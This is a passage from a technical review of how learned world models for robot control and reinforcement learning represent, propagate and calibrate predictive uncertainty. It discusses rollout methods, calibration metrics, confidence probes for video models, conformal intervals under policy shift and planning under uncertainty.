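The choice mattered little in Chua and colleagues' tests, which compared TS1 and TS∞ with moment matching and with passing only the mean forward on four simulated control tasks. The type of model had a larger effect on the final reward. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except balancing a pole on a cart, and a single deterministic network did worst. Moment matching worked on low-dimensional tasks but was unreliable on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. PETS replans after every action, which probably hides much of the difference between the propagation methods, because a forecast that is too wide or too narrow at step 20 has only a weak effect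 on the first action.

### Rollouts without the model's ignorance

Some agents use rollouts to train a policy instead of to compare plans. These rollouts should be as random as the real world, without extra noise from uncertainty about the model. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2025) shows that sampling an ensemble member at each step, as TS1 does, overstates the randomness even in a simple random walk. In the drift example, TS1 gives a variance of 0.4 after 20 steps, of which the noise accounts for only 0.2.

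Their method, Infoprop, removes the excess. It first combines the members' predictions into one Gaussian with mean $\bar\mu$ and variance $\bar v$, giving more weight to members that predict less noise. The disagreement $d$ is the average squared distance of the members' means from $\bar\mu$. Infoprop then draws a sample $\hat z$ from a randomly chosen member, as TS1 would, but treats it as a noisy sensor reading of the true next state. In one dimension,

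$$K = \frac{\bar v}{\bar v + d}, \qquad \tilde z \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\bar\mu + K(\hat z - \bar\mu),\; (1-K)\,\bar v\big)$$

This is a Kalman update in which disagreement takes the place of sensor noise. If $\bar v$ and $d$ are both 0.01, the gain is 0.5. The sample $\hat z$ has variance 0.02, so $\tilde z$ has variance 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.01, which is the noise variance $\bar v$ without the disagreement $d$.

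Drawing directly from the combined Gaussian would give the same spread, but going through $\hat z$ also provides a measure of lost information, the entropy of $\tilde z$ given $\hat z$. If the members agree, $\hat z$ determines the next state and no information is lost. Infoprop stops a rollout if the loss at a single step exceeds the 99th percentile of the losses on real transitions, which suggests that the model is in an unfamiliar region, or if the running total exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile, which suggests that many small errors have accumulated.

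The stopping rules matter because the spread of the rollouts no longer reflects the model's uncertainty. Infoprop assumes that the ensemble is unbiased wherever it is used. If the five drifts instead scatter independently around the true one, their average is typically off by about 0.045 per step, or 0.9 after 20 steps, which is twice the spread of the rollouts. The rollouts would then look like real experience but be centred in the wrong place.

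Frauenknecht and colleagues tested Infoprop on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An earlier method, MBPO, ran rollouts of 11 steps, and its successor MACURA stopped after 10 or fewer. Infoprop ran up to 100 steps, and its rollouts stayed closer to the real distribution. Agents trained on them matched or beat MACURA on most of the simulated tasks and clearly beat MBPO. Learning was unstable on a simulated humanoid, and rollouts on a four-legged ant became shorter during training. Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute the shorter ant rollouts to the model overfitting its earliest data, and they suspect that the networks that estimate value overfit too.

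The method has since worked on a real robot. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) report that a small self-balancing unicycle robot learned to race from 11 minutes of real data and substantially outperformed a conventional planning controller. The paper also explains why stopping helps. The gap between the reward a policy earns in the model and in reality has an upper bound that grows with rollout length and with the worst one-step error in the region the rollouts visit. Short rollouts reduce the gap but make an agent short-sighted, whereas stopping only where the model is unreliable allows longer rollouts elsewhere.

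### Cutting rollouts short during training

Early methods cut rollouts off on a preset schedule. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe MBPO this way, as do Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), but the survey *World Models* (2026) describes it as using its ensemble to find the horizon beyond which predictions become unreliable. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz's paper, *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, applies an uncertainty-based cut-off at a different stage, when training the world model itself. Other methods let uncertain rollouts continue and subtract a penalty from their reward.

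Many world models train by predicting a long sequence from their own outputs. Early in training, the later predictions are nearly worthless, so computing them wastes time. Zymla and colleagues give a recurrent network five output heads and measure the variance between the heads' means. After a warm-up, each training rollout stops once this variance reaches a threshold, with a minimum of 4 steps and a maximum of 32. The threshold is the variance at the second forecast step when the warm-up ends. As the model improves, its rollouts grow longer without a preset schedule.

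They tested this on about six million recorded transitions of ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, and compared it with fixed lengths and with RWM-U, an earlier training scheme. The errors are root-mean-square on held-out data.

| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout steps computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| 8 steps after warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
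| RWM-U | 0.321 | 0.419 | 4,800 |
| Adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The adaptive scheme needs 72 per cent less rollout computation than always using 32 steps. Most of that saving comes from using short rollouts, because a fixed length of 8 needs nearly as little computation as the adaptive scheme and is more accurate over 32 steps. Adapting the length helps at 160 steps, where the error is 15 per cent lower than with the fixed length of 8.

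Zymla and colleagues also tried dropout with ten passes per prediction. At dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.4, nearly all rollouts stopped at the four-step minimum, and rollout length adapted clearly only at a rate of 0.8. They recommend the ensemble because it does not depend on the dropout rate.

### Forecasts that form a possible path

A direct predictor can give the correct distribution for every step and still produce impossible trajectories. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle on the left or the right with equal probability, and the network outputs a correct two-part mixture for each of the next eight steps. If the planner samples each step separately, on average only one path in 128 stays on one side, and the rest jump through the obstacle.

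The correct distributions at each step, the marginals, do not determine how the steps go together. The separate mixtures define the joint distribution as a product of sums, and the remedy is to swap the order:

$$\prod_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(z_{t+h};\, \mu_{k,h}, \Sigma_{k,h}) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{h=1}^{H} \mathcal{N}(z_{t+h};\, \mu_{k,h}, \Sigma_{k,h})$$

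On the right, the model samples a component $k$ once and keeps it for the whole trajectory, so each component describes a complete path. Both sides have the same marginal at every step.

Huang's third experiment with MDN-VJEPA, the mixture version of VJEPA, tests this on simulated video. An object moves across the frame and then turns down, continues straight or turns up, and the earlier frames give no clue which it will do. A fixed formula turns each frame into 12 numbers, so the experiment tests only the predictor. Both mixtures have three components. Huang sampled 64 trajectories per case and repeated the experiment with five seeds.

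| Predictor | Energy distance to the true trajectories |
|---|---|
| One point per step | 2.253 |
| One Gaussian per step | 0.670 |
| Mixture, component chosen at each step | 0.625 |
| Mixture, component chosen once per trajectory | 0.015 |

The mixture that sampled a component at each step recovered all three branches at every step, with an average error of 0.012 in their probabilities. But 99.6 per cent of its trajectories switched branch at least once, and it modelled whole trajectories barely better than a single Gaussian. When the component was sampled only once per trajectory, no trajectory switched branch, and the error in the branch probabilities was similar, at 0.014. The closest of 64 samples from this second model had an average error of 0.043, compared with 0.041 when the samples came from the true generator.

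The three components matched the three futures exactly, which a designer usually can't arrange. A component chosen once for the whole trajectory also has to cover every later decision. A robot that can pass each obstacle on the left or right has four possible routes past two obstacles and 1,024 past ten. A rollout from a one-step model can handle this repeated branching with two components because it chooses a component at each step, provided that its latent state records which side the robot is on, so that a robot on the left at step 5 starts step 6 from the left.

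### Making the two routes agree

A model with both a direct predictor and a one-step predictor can forecast a future state directly or by applying the one-step predictor repeatedly. By the Chapman–Kolmogorov relation, the two forecasts should match. Huang adds a training term that penalizes the energy distance between them. This term treats the direct forecast as fixed, so it changes only the one-step model.

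The fourth experiment uses an artificial world with a three-dimensional state. At each step the state branches in one of two directions, and one coordinate stores recent turns, which makes a direction more likely to persist. Huang trained one model, copied it, and continued training the copies with and without the consistency term. With the term, the distance between the two forecasts fell at horizons of 2, 4, 8 and 12 steps (from 0.0186 to 0.0148 at 4 steps, for example) but did not change noticeably at 16. The average distance over the horizons, adjusted for the natural spread at each, fell by 15.9 per cent, and it fell in all five seeds.

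Adding the term made the chained forecast less accurate at 16 steps. Its energy distance from the true distribution rose from 0.0041 to 0.0064, while that of the direct forecast fell from 0.0060 to 0.0054. The chained forecast had been the more accurate of the two before the term was added, so the term pulled the better forecast towards the worse one. These differences are small and vary between seeds, and a second accuracy measure, the energy score, changed by only about 0.2 per cent.

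The drawback was clearer in Huang's navigation task. The term reduced the disagreement between the two forecasts by about 22 per cent and slightly improved the chained forecast. But the direct forecast's distance from the true distribution rose from 0.0026 to 0.0121, and the average error in its branch probabilities rose from 0.016 to 0.054. Huang therefore treats the term as a way to make forecasts consistent, not necessarily accurate.

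### Keeping uncertainty from fading

A predictor can also lose uncertainty during a rollout, for instance by moving distinct possibilities towards one typical state. *UWM-JEPA* (Radha and Goktas, 2026) rules this out by design. Its latent state is a density matrix, a tool from quantum physics that can represent a probability distribution because its eigenvalues are nonnegative and sum to 1. In the tiger problem, for example, the belief of 0.85 and 0.15 becomes a 2 × 2 matrix with those numbers on the diagonal.

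Observations change the eigenvalues, as an update step should. Prediction multiplies the matrix $\rho$ on both sides by a learned matrix $U$:

$$\rho' = U \rho\, U^{\dagger}$$

Here $U$ is unitary, the complex-number counterpart of a rotation, and $U^{\dagger}$ is its inverse. This transformation changes which situations the eigenvalues correspond to but not their values, so the entropy stays constant however long the rollout runs.

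The guarantee covers the whole 16-dimensional state, but the training loss and the tests use only an 8-dimensional part of it, so information can move out of that part during a rollout and become unreadable. The same constraint also stops the total uncertainty from growing. In the linear example with $a = 0.9$, a known state should become uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.23 after 20 steps, and uncertainty about the starting state should shrink. A rotation of the whole state cannot produce either change. The constraint suits worlds with an unknown but fixed factor and little fresh noise, such as a spring whose velocity the agent cannot see.

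Radha and Goktas tested the model on such a system. They trained linear regressions to recover the hidden state from the latent state and measured how much $R^2$ dropped when the model predicted without observations, relative to an encoder that saw them. They compared the model with one that uses an LSTM and has about as many parameters, and trained both on predictions 5 steps ahead.

| Steps without observations | Loss of $R^2$, UWM-JEPA | Loss of $R^2$, LSTM version |
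|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.413 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.091 | 0.013 |
| 10 | −0.042 | 0.062 |
| 20 | 0.584 | 0.502 |

UWM-JEPA keeps far more information than the LSTM version at 1 and 3 steps. The LSTM version does better at 5 steps, the horizon it was trained on, and by 20 steps both forecasts are useless. UWM-JEPA's advantage is therefore in the intermediate states, which a planner would need if its objective depends on them. Better encoding of the past doesn't explain this advantage, because regressions on the two encoders recovered the hidden velocity about equally well (0.901 and 0.894).

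In another test the model had to predict the sign of the hidden velocity five steps ahead. UWM-JEPA was right 77 per cent of the time with the actions and 73 per cent without them. The LSTM version gave the same answer for every example and scored 53 per cent, so it is a weak baseline. Both models learned from simulated futures under alternative actions, which requires a simulator. When UWM-JEPA trained on recorded futures instead, it learned to mostly ignore the actions. Radha and Goktas did not check whether the eigenvalues match the true probabilities of the hidden states, so the experiments show that the model retains information about those states but not that its uncertainty is well calibrated.

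## Whether the stated uncertainty matches the actual error

A network can output a standard deviation of 0.2 for a robot's position no matter how large its actual errors are. Checking that number requires recorded outcomes that the model did not train on and a measure that compares them with the forecast. A world model can do well on one such measure and badly on another.

### Coverage, scores and ranking

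Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. If a Gaussian forecast is calibrated, 68 per cent of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of its mean and 95 per cent within two. A reliability curve plots observed frequency against stated probability at every probability level, and a calibrated model gives a diagonal line.

For yes-or-no events, such as whether a predicted image patch will be accurate, the tester groups predictions by their stated probability. If the group near 0.9 contains 200 predictions and 150 come true, the observed frequency is 0.75, a gap of 0.15. The expected calibration error is the average gap across groups, weighted by the number of predictions in each group.

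Negative log-likelihood and the energy score both evaluate the whole predicted distribution. They are proper scoring rules, so the true distribution gets the best score on average, but they penalise mistakes differently. Suppose the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and four models predict the right mean but different standard deviations. Lower is better for both scores.

| Stated standard deviation | Coverage at one | Coverage at two | Negative log-likelihood | Energy score |
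|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 16% | 48.6 | 0.745 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 68% | 2.23 | 0.610 |
| 1 | 68% | 95% | 1.42 | 0.564 |
| 2 | 95% | 100% | 1.74 | 0.656 |

Likelihood penalizes severe overconfidence far more than the energy score does. The two scores also differ on whether stating half the true spread is worse than stating double. Accurate predicted means can improve either score, as can accurate spreads, so testers usually report coverage too.

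Coverage can also mislead, because it is an average over situations. Suppose that half of all scenes are quiet, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.1, and half are busy, with errors of standard deviation 1. A model that states a standard deviation of 0.47 everywhere has 68 per cent coverage at one standard deviation, which is the correct figure for normal errors, but it covers nearly every outcome in quiet scenes and only 36 per cent in busy ones. Coverage at two standard deviations reveals the miscalibration, because it is 83 per cent instead of 95.

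Rank correlation measures whether the model is more uncertain where its error is larger. Spearman's version replaces each uncertainty and each error with its rank and correlates the ranks, so it is +1 if a larger uncertainty always goes with a larger error. Multiplying every uncertainty by ten doesn't change the correlation, because the order stays the same. The model that outputs 0.47 everywhere has no ranking ability.

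### Right order, wrong size

Suppose a robot's position error is typically 0.1 metres after one step, 0.4 after ten and 1.5 after a hundred, and the model's stated standard deviations are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05. The stated uncertainty grows with the error, so a planner could use it to decide which steps of a rollout to trust less, but not to compute the risk of a collision. A wall one metre from the predicted position at step 100 would be 20 of the model's standard deviations away, while the real chance of reaching it is about one in four. Multiplying every standard deviation by 5 would correct the first but leave the last at a sixth of the typical error.

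Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found this pattern in a published system. The Robotic World Model is a learned simulator of ANYmal D, the four-legged robot that Zymla and colleagues also used. Its follow-up, RWM-U, adds an ensemble of five predictors and subtracts their disagreement from the reward during policy training in the simulator. Singh rebuilt the dynamics model from the papers and, before any training, confirmed that its losses and gradients matched those of the released code.

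Singh reproduced the main claim made for the original model. Over 368 steps, a model trained on one-step targets had 5.9 times the error of one trained on its own rollouts, and rollout training had lower error on all ten recorded episodes when Singh held each out in turn. For single-step prediction on short windows, one-step training was slightly better overall, but on only six of the ten episodes. Singh's tests of the claims about training sequence length and rival architectures were too weak to settle either.

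On the released checkpoint, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90 over 100 steps, but only 4.6 per cent of the errors were within one standard deviation, against the 68 per cent that calibration requires. Coverage was already only 16 per cent at the first step, so the shortfall is not only a result of errors outgrowing the spread during the rollout.

A high rank correlation between disagreement and error can be partly trivial. Both tend to grow during a rollout, so a step counter would also rank the errors fairly well. Singh found that disagreement ranked them better than the counter at every horizon from 8 steps onwards. Disagreement also did better than the size of the model's predicted movement on 70 shorter stretches of data, but Singh's planned test on whole trajectories could not separate the two.

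The members' own noise estimates, the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, were 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error. The cause is the loss. The released code draws a sample from the predicted Gaussian and penalises its squared distance from the target $y$, which on average gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu + \sigma\epsilon - y)^2\big] = (\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

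This loss is smallest at $\sigma = 0$, whatever the mean, because unlike the Gaussian likelihood it has no term that opposes a small $\sigma$. On synthetic data with known noise, the released loss produced noise estimates 22 times too small, while the likelihood recovered 98 per cent of the true level. The RWM-U paper attributes the low values to little randomness in the environment. Its policy never uses the noise estimates, so the collapse affects that interpretation but not the reward penalty.

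The disagreement is too small for two other reasons. The five members share one recurrent network, which holds 89 per cent of each member's parameters, and differ only in small output heads. The released rollout also feeds the average prediction back to all five, which keeps their predictions from diverging. Rolling each member forward on its own predictions, as in Chua and colleagues' TS∞ scheme, raised coverage over 100 steps from 4.6 to 33 per cent. Singh's own models, scored on held-out episodes with separate rollouts, had coverage of 42 per cent with five members sharing a network and 48 per cent with three members trained independently.

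Rescaling the spread afterwards helps only partly. The multiplier that would restore 68 per cent coverage on the released checkpoint is 6.6 at one step, 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368, so no single multiplier works at every horizon. Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each horizon on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. Coverage at one standard deviation was within ten points of the target at every horizon. At two standard deviations it was 84 per cent over 100 steps instead of 95, because large errors are more common than under a Gaussian. The retrained models, tested on unseen episodes, were calibrated in only 72 of 180 separate checks, even though coverage pooled over all the checks was 67 per cent.

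The data limit how much anyone can conclude from this. The release contains ten 20-second episodes of one robot with one gait. Singh's initial test set was two of those episodes, which yield four non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps. If two models were equally good, all four comparisons would favour the same one with probability 1/8, so even a unanimous result is weak evidence. Cutting the recordings into thousands of overlapping windows would not add independent evidence. Holding out every episode in turn raised the count to 20, but the models being compared then share most of their training data. Singh could not find out which recordings the released checkpoint was trained on, so the checkpoint's figures may come partly from data it had already seen. Singh also trained no policy, so it is unclear how much the wrong scale harms a robot's performance.

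### Rollouts that return to familiar ground

RWM-U predicts directly measured quantities such as joint angles and speeds, and its uncertainty at least rose with its error. In an RSSM, whose states are learned, uncertainty can fail to rise with error. *Biased Dreams*, by a group at RWTH Aachen University, tested Gaussian and categorical RSSMs on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker move. The group trained five seeds per task for a million environment steps. Beside each world model, they trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state and recorded how much the networks disagreed.

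For each trained model, the Aachen group collected 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random starts. They picked the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones. From each chosen state, they ran ten rollouts in which the model received a new image at every step and ten in which it had only its own predictions. An added decoder turned the latent states into body positions. The group replayed the same actions in the simulator from the same start to get the true positions, then measured the average absolute difference between the decoded and true positions.

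When the model received images, its position error stayed low from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts it began high and fell as the images corrected the state. Without images, the error kept growing from both kinds of start, but the ensemble's disagreement did not grow with it. From familiar starts, disagreement stayed low throughout. From unfamiliar starts, it was high at first, which correctly indicated a problem, but it soon fell to the level of the familiar rollouts while the position error kept increasing.

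The group's proposed explanation is that the latent dynamics pull rollouts towards regions that the training data cover well. Suppose a robot is in an unfamiliar stairwell, and after one poor prediction the model's latent state represents the fourth-floor corridor, which is well covered in training. The ensemble members then agree about every later step along that corridor. Their predictions are accurate for the corridor, but the rollout is wrong because the robot isn't there. Disagreement measures how well the data support the current transition, so it doesn't reflect an error made twenty steps earlier.

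Over all 1,000 starts and five seeds, the model systematically predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave when it ran without images, while the difference was close to zero with images. Dreamer trains its policy on such rollouts without images. The well-covered regions of the latent space come largely from a trained policy's own successful behaviour, so a rollout that drifts into them also drifts towards high rewards.

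For contrast, the group examined the ensemble from Infoprop, which predicts measured body states of a simulated cheetah. Its rollout from an unfamiliar start became unstable, as earlier work had reported for such models. Both its error and its uncertainty rose, so an alarm based on ensemble disagreement would have worked.

The evidence is strongest for position error and reward, where the curves use hundreds or thousands of rollouts per task. The evidence for a pull towards familiar regions consists of two-dimensional projections of the latent space, drawn for the best seed of each task, and the comparison with the body-state ensemble uses example rollouts from two different versions of the cheetah. The researchers present these plots as observations, not definitive findings. They also chose the unfamiliar starts for their extreme disagreement, so some decline in disagreement afterwards would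 be likely even without any pull. This selection effect does not explain why the error grows while disagreement stays at its normal level.

They suspect the cause is how RSSMs learn their latent dynamics, and they think a better ensemble alone would not be enough. The possible remedies they list include more principled inference, like the kind Becker and Neumann proposed.

### A doubt that accumulates

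If each step's uncertainty leaves no record of earlier mistakes, the agent can carry the record separately. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, do this with LucidWM, a modification for any world model with categorical latent variables. The transition network still outputs one number per possible value, but LucidWM converts these into nonnegative amounts of evidence. If $S$ is the total evidence for a variable with $K$ values, and $\hat p$ is the share of the evidence that each value has, then

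$$u = \frac{2}{2+S}, \qquad p = (1-u)\,\hat p + \frac{u}{K}.$$

The doubt $u$ is 0.01 if $S = 198$, 0.1 if $S = 18$ and 0.5 if $S = 2$. Two situations can have the same $\hat p$ but very different doubts, a difference that an ordinary softmax output can't express. DreamerV3 mixes 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into every prediction, which is the special case where the doubt is 0.01 everywhere.

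Fitting the data determines $\hat p$ but leaves the total evidence largely unconstrained, so Wen and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the evidence towards zero. The need to predict sharply keeps the evidence high for combinations of scene and action that the agent has experienced, but elsewhere the penalty can reduce it. The overall level of doubt therefore depends on the strength of the penalty, which the designer chooses, and a doubt of 0.1 does not mean a 10 per cent chance of error.

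LucidWM turns each step's average doubt $\bar u$ into a trust of $(1-\bar u)/0.99$ and multiplies the trusts along the rollout. Fifteen steps with a doubt of 0.05 leave a trust of 0.54. A single step with a doubt of 0.5 halves the trust in everything after it, even if the rollout then returns to familiar states, the case where disagreement failed in the Aachen experiments. During policy training, low trust at a step shifts weight from the rest of the imagined rollout to the learned estimate of future reward at that step.

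The comparisons cover four base models (DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer, EMERALD and OC-STORM) and seventeen other ways to read out uncertainty, including the entropy of the prediction, ensembles and dropout. In one test, the agent learned a maze, and the researchers then opened a sealed door to a new room with familiar walls. The table gives each readout's AUC for telling frames of the new room from familiar ones (0.5 is chance).

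| Base model | LucidWM | Best of the other readouts | Entropy of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Most of the other readouts scored below 0.5, so they ranked the new room as more familiar than the old ones. An ensemble of separately trained DreamerV3 models scored 0.21. The room may be an unusually hard case for some of these readouts. Reconstruction error scored between 0.05 and 0.09 wherever it was available, so the new room was easier to reconstruct than almost any familiar frame.

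A second test replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones and divided each readout's value by its value under the true actions. LucidWM had the highest ratio for every base model and task. On the cheetah task with DreamerV3, its ratio was 2.33 against 1.14 for the next-best readout, but in the least favourable case it was only 1.15 against 1.14. A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean better separation, because a readout that always stays between 10 and 11 can't have a ratio above 1.1 even if it separates the two conditions perfectly.

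The most informative test uses trust to filter imagined steps. Wen and colleagues imagined 15 steps from each of 480 real states per run, discarded the least trusted fifth of all steps and measured how much the average error fell. Discarding the deepest steps worked just as well, so trust again did no better than a step counter. When they ranked steps only against others at the same depth, filtering by trust still reduced the error by up to 23 per cent, while filtering by entropy barely reduced it on two of the three tasks. On a cheetah controlled from images, filtering by accumulated trust reduced the error over all depths by 32 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the doubt of a single step.

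They also report a test in a maze with a repainted dead end. An agent that turned back whenever its doubt stayed high reached the goal in 190 steps, while the same agent without this rule took 362. This comparison is one pair of runs with one seed. In another demonstration, the doubt crossed its alarm threshold before each of 20 consecutive falls, while entropy gave no warning before any of them. All these tests measure ranking and detection, so they do not establish whether the size of the doubt matches the size of the actual error.

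### Confidence in generated video

Ensembles are impractical for video models with billions of parameters, so recent work trains a small extra network, a probe, on the model's internal features. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a probe called C3 that outputs, for each element of the latent video, the probability $q$ that the element's error is below a chosen threshold. One version of its training loss is the Brier score, $(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the error is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. This is a proper scoring rule, so the probe minimizes its expected loss by outputting the true probability.

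On test videos of a robot arm from the Bridge dataset, all three versions of C3 had low calibration errors, but the correlation between confidence and error was weak for two of them. It was −0.373 for the version with one fixed threshold and −0.172 for the version that accepts any threshold, whereas a perfect signal would be near −1. The third version, which sorts errors into bins, had a positive correlation until the researchers left out the bins for large errors, which were rare in the data.

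This is the reverse of RWM-U's problem, and it is possible because a probe can be calibrated without distinguishing accurate patches from inaccurate ones. If 90 per cent of patches are accurate, a probe that outputs 0.9 for every patch is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which patches to distrust. Its Brier score would be 0.09, while a probe that output 1 for every accurate patch and 0 for every inaccurate one would score 0.

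Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 real trajectories with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or grippers. C3's confidence maps marked the regions where the generated video was wrong, such as a background object that the arm approached. Mei and colleagues describe the estimates as calibrated in these settings, but their theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution.

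Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ConfAL-WM*, adapted the approach to a robot video model with 2.33 billion parameters and a probe with 8.2 million. Its risk scores ranked errors better, with Spearman correlations of 0.54 for patches, 0.59 for frames and 0.595 for tasks. The AUC for finding the worst 5 per cent of patches was 0.761, but only about a quarter of the patches with the highest predicted risk were among those with the highest error. Liu and colleagues call the result an ordinal signal, suitable for choosing which tasks need more training data. They compared probe designs on single prediction steps and left tests along free-running rollouts to future work.

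Other signals need no extra training. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter model with Dreamer 4's design on 200 simulated tasks and measured three quantities while it generated video: how much a predicted latent state changes when the model decodes it to an image and encodes it again, how much the prediction fluctuates between denoising steps, and how much it varies with the random noise that starts the generation. Busy scenes raise all three, so Hansen and Wang divided each by the typical motion in the task. On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, all three rose with the real rollout error, and large values clustered where the training data were sparse.

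Hansen and Wang interpret variation between noise seeds as epistemic uncertainty, but a flow model should vary with its noise when more than one future is possible. A correct model of the robot that may pass on the left or the right would show high variation. *MEND* (2026) also detects errors without labels, with an AUC of up to 0.80, and finds that a few patches of the latent state contain a disproportionate share of the error. An average over the whole frame can hide the error in these patches.

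### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction sets the size of an interval from observed errors, without assuming that the model or its uncertainty is accurate. In the common split version, the tester computes a score for each of a set of recorded outcomes that the model did not train on, such as the distance between the predicted and actual latent state. With 99 scores, the radius for 90 per cent coverage is the 90th smallest score. If a new score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores, it lies within the radius with probability 90/100.

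Conformal prediction assumes only that the old and new scores are exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this assumption. The score can also include a learned uncertainty. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) divides errors by a predicted covariance, which determines only the shape of the prediction region, and uses conformal prediction to set its size. This suits a model whose predicted uncertainties rank errors well but have the wrong scale.

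An agent that acts on its model breaks the assumption that new errors follow the same distribution as the recorded ones. Suppose 80 per cent of the recorded movements are slow, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 20 per cent are fast, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 2. An interval of radius 1 then covers 90 per cent of the errors. If a new planner makes 80 per cent fast movements, the same interval covers all the slow ones and half the fast ones, so coverage falls to 60 per cent even though neither the model nor the world has changed.

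Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured this effect on a frozen world model, using 192 one-step transitions from 15 episodes of a real robot arm. The model's error correlated strongly with movement size (0.80). They drew calibration data that favoured small movements and test data that favoured large ones. As they increased this contrast in stages, the coverage of nominal 90 per cent intervals fell from 90.2 per cent with no contrast to 81.6, 69.0 and finally 55.0 per cent.

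Their correction weights each calibration error by how often the new policy would produce that situation relative to the old one. In the example above, a fast movement gets a weight of 4 and a slow one 1/4, and the radius becomes 1.75, which restores 90 per cent coverage. On the robot data, coverage under the largest shift returned to 91.0 per cent with the exact weights. It was 90.9 per cent with weights from a classifier trained to tell the old policy's situations from the new one's, which needed no outcomes from the new policy.

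Large weights reduce the effective number of calibration examples. Under the largest shift, 500 examples were equivalent to about 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at 5 raised that number to 125 but lowered coverage to 83.8 per cent, because the capped weights correspond to a different policy. The weighting also fails if the new policy does things that the old one never did, or if the environment changes.

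Mittal and Gupta's test favoured the method. They created the shift by resampling, so no new policy drove the robot, and the classifier received exactly the quantity that defined the shift. With a real policy, the weight has to include how often each policy reaches a state as well as how often it chooses the action there. The guarantee also holds only on average over situations and for one step. In the example, the corrected radius of 1.75 covers every slow movement but only 87.5 per cent of the fast ones.

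Systems that use conformal sets in a planner make the same assumption. *Pixels to Proofs* restricts plans to a region containing most of the calibration states, which keeps the model away from unfamiliar states, but its guarantee still assumes that errors during control are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) instead calibrates a KL-divergence ball around the predicted latent distribution. In its analysis, the 90 per cent coverage is also an average over calibration sets. With 99 calibration scores, the coverage a particular user gets is typically between 84 and 96 per cent.

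Calibration data are scarcer for long rollouts because errors within a rollout depend on each other, so the exchangeable units are whole episodes. *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) calibrates how many steps a model can predict before its error exceeds a tolerance, and mentions adaptive variants of conformal prediction that relax the exchangeability assumption when the data drift. With one score per episode, a 90 per cent guarantee needs at least nine calibration episodes and a 95 per cent guarantee needs 19. Singh's dataset has ten episodes, too few for the 95 per cent guarantee.

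## Choosing actions with a distribution over futures

A planner has to turn a distribution over futures into one action. It could average the futures and choose the action whose average future has the lowest cost. In general, though, the cost of the average future differs from the average cost of the futures:

$$C(\mathbb{E}[Z]) \neq \mathbb{E}[C(Z)]$$

Scoring only the average predicted position can misjudge the risk of a collision. Suppose a robot ends up at −1 or +1 with equal probability, and a collision carries a penalty of 10. Its average position is 0. If the obstacle is at 0, the average position gets a penalty of 10, but the expected penalty is 0 because the robot never ends up there. If the obstacle is at +1, the average position gets no penalty, but the expected penalty is 5 because the robot collides half the time.

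### When planning on the average is enough

Under some conditions both calculations pick the same action. In the VJEPA paper, Huang proves this for a cost that is quadratic in the next state, plus any cost $r(u)$ for the action $u$ itself. If the predicted next state has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and $z^\star$ is the target, the expected cost is

$$(\mu - z^\star)^\top Q\,(\mu - z^\star) + r(u) + \text{tr}(Q\Sigma)$$

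If $\Sigma$ is the same for every action, planning with the mean is optimal, as in the certainty-equivalence principle. The last term is the only one that depends on $\Sigma$, so it then raises every score equally. Huang also assumes a Gaussian prediction, whose mean is the most likely future, so planning with the most likely future is also optimal under the same condition.

The formula holds for any distribution with that mean and covariance. When the cost is quadratic, having several separate futures therefore doesn't harm planning on the mean, but it does harm planning on the most likely future. Suppose a robot will be at +1 with probability 0.7 and at −1 with probability 0.3, and an action can shift both positions by the same amount. The shift that minimizes the expected squared distance from 0 is −0.4, but a planner that considers only the most likely position would choose −1.

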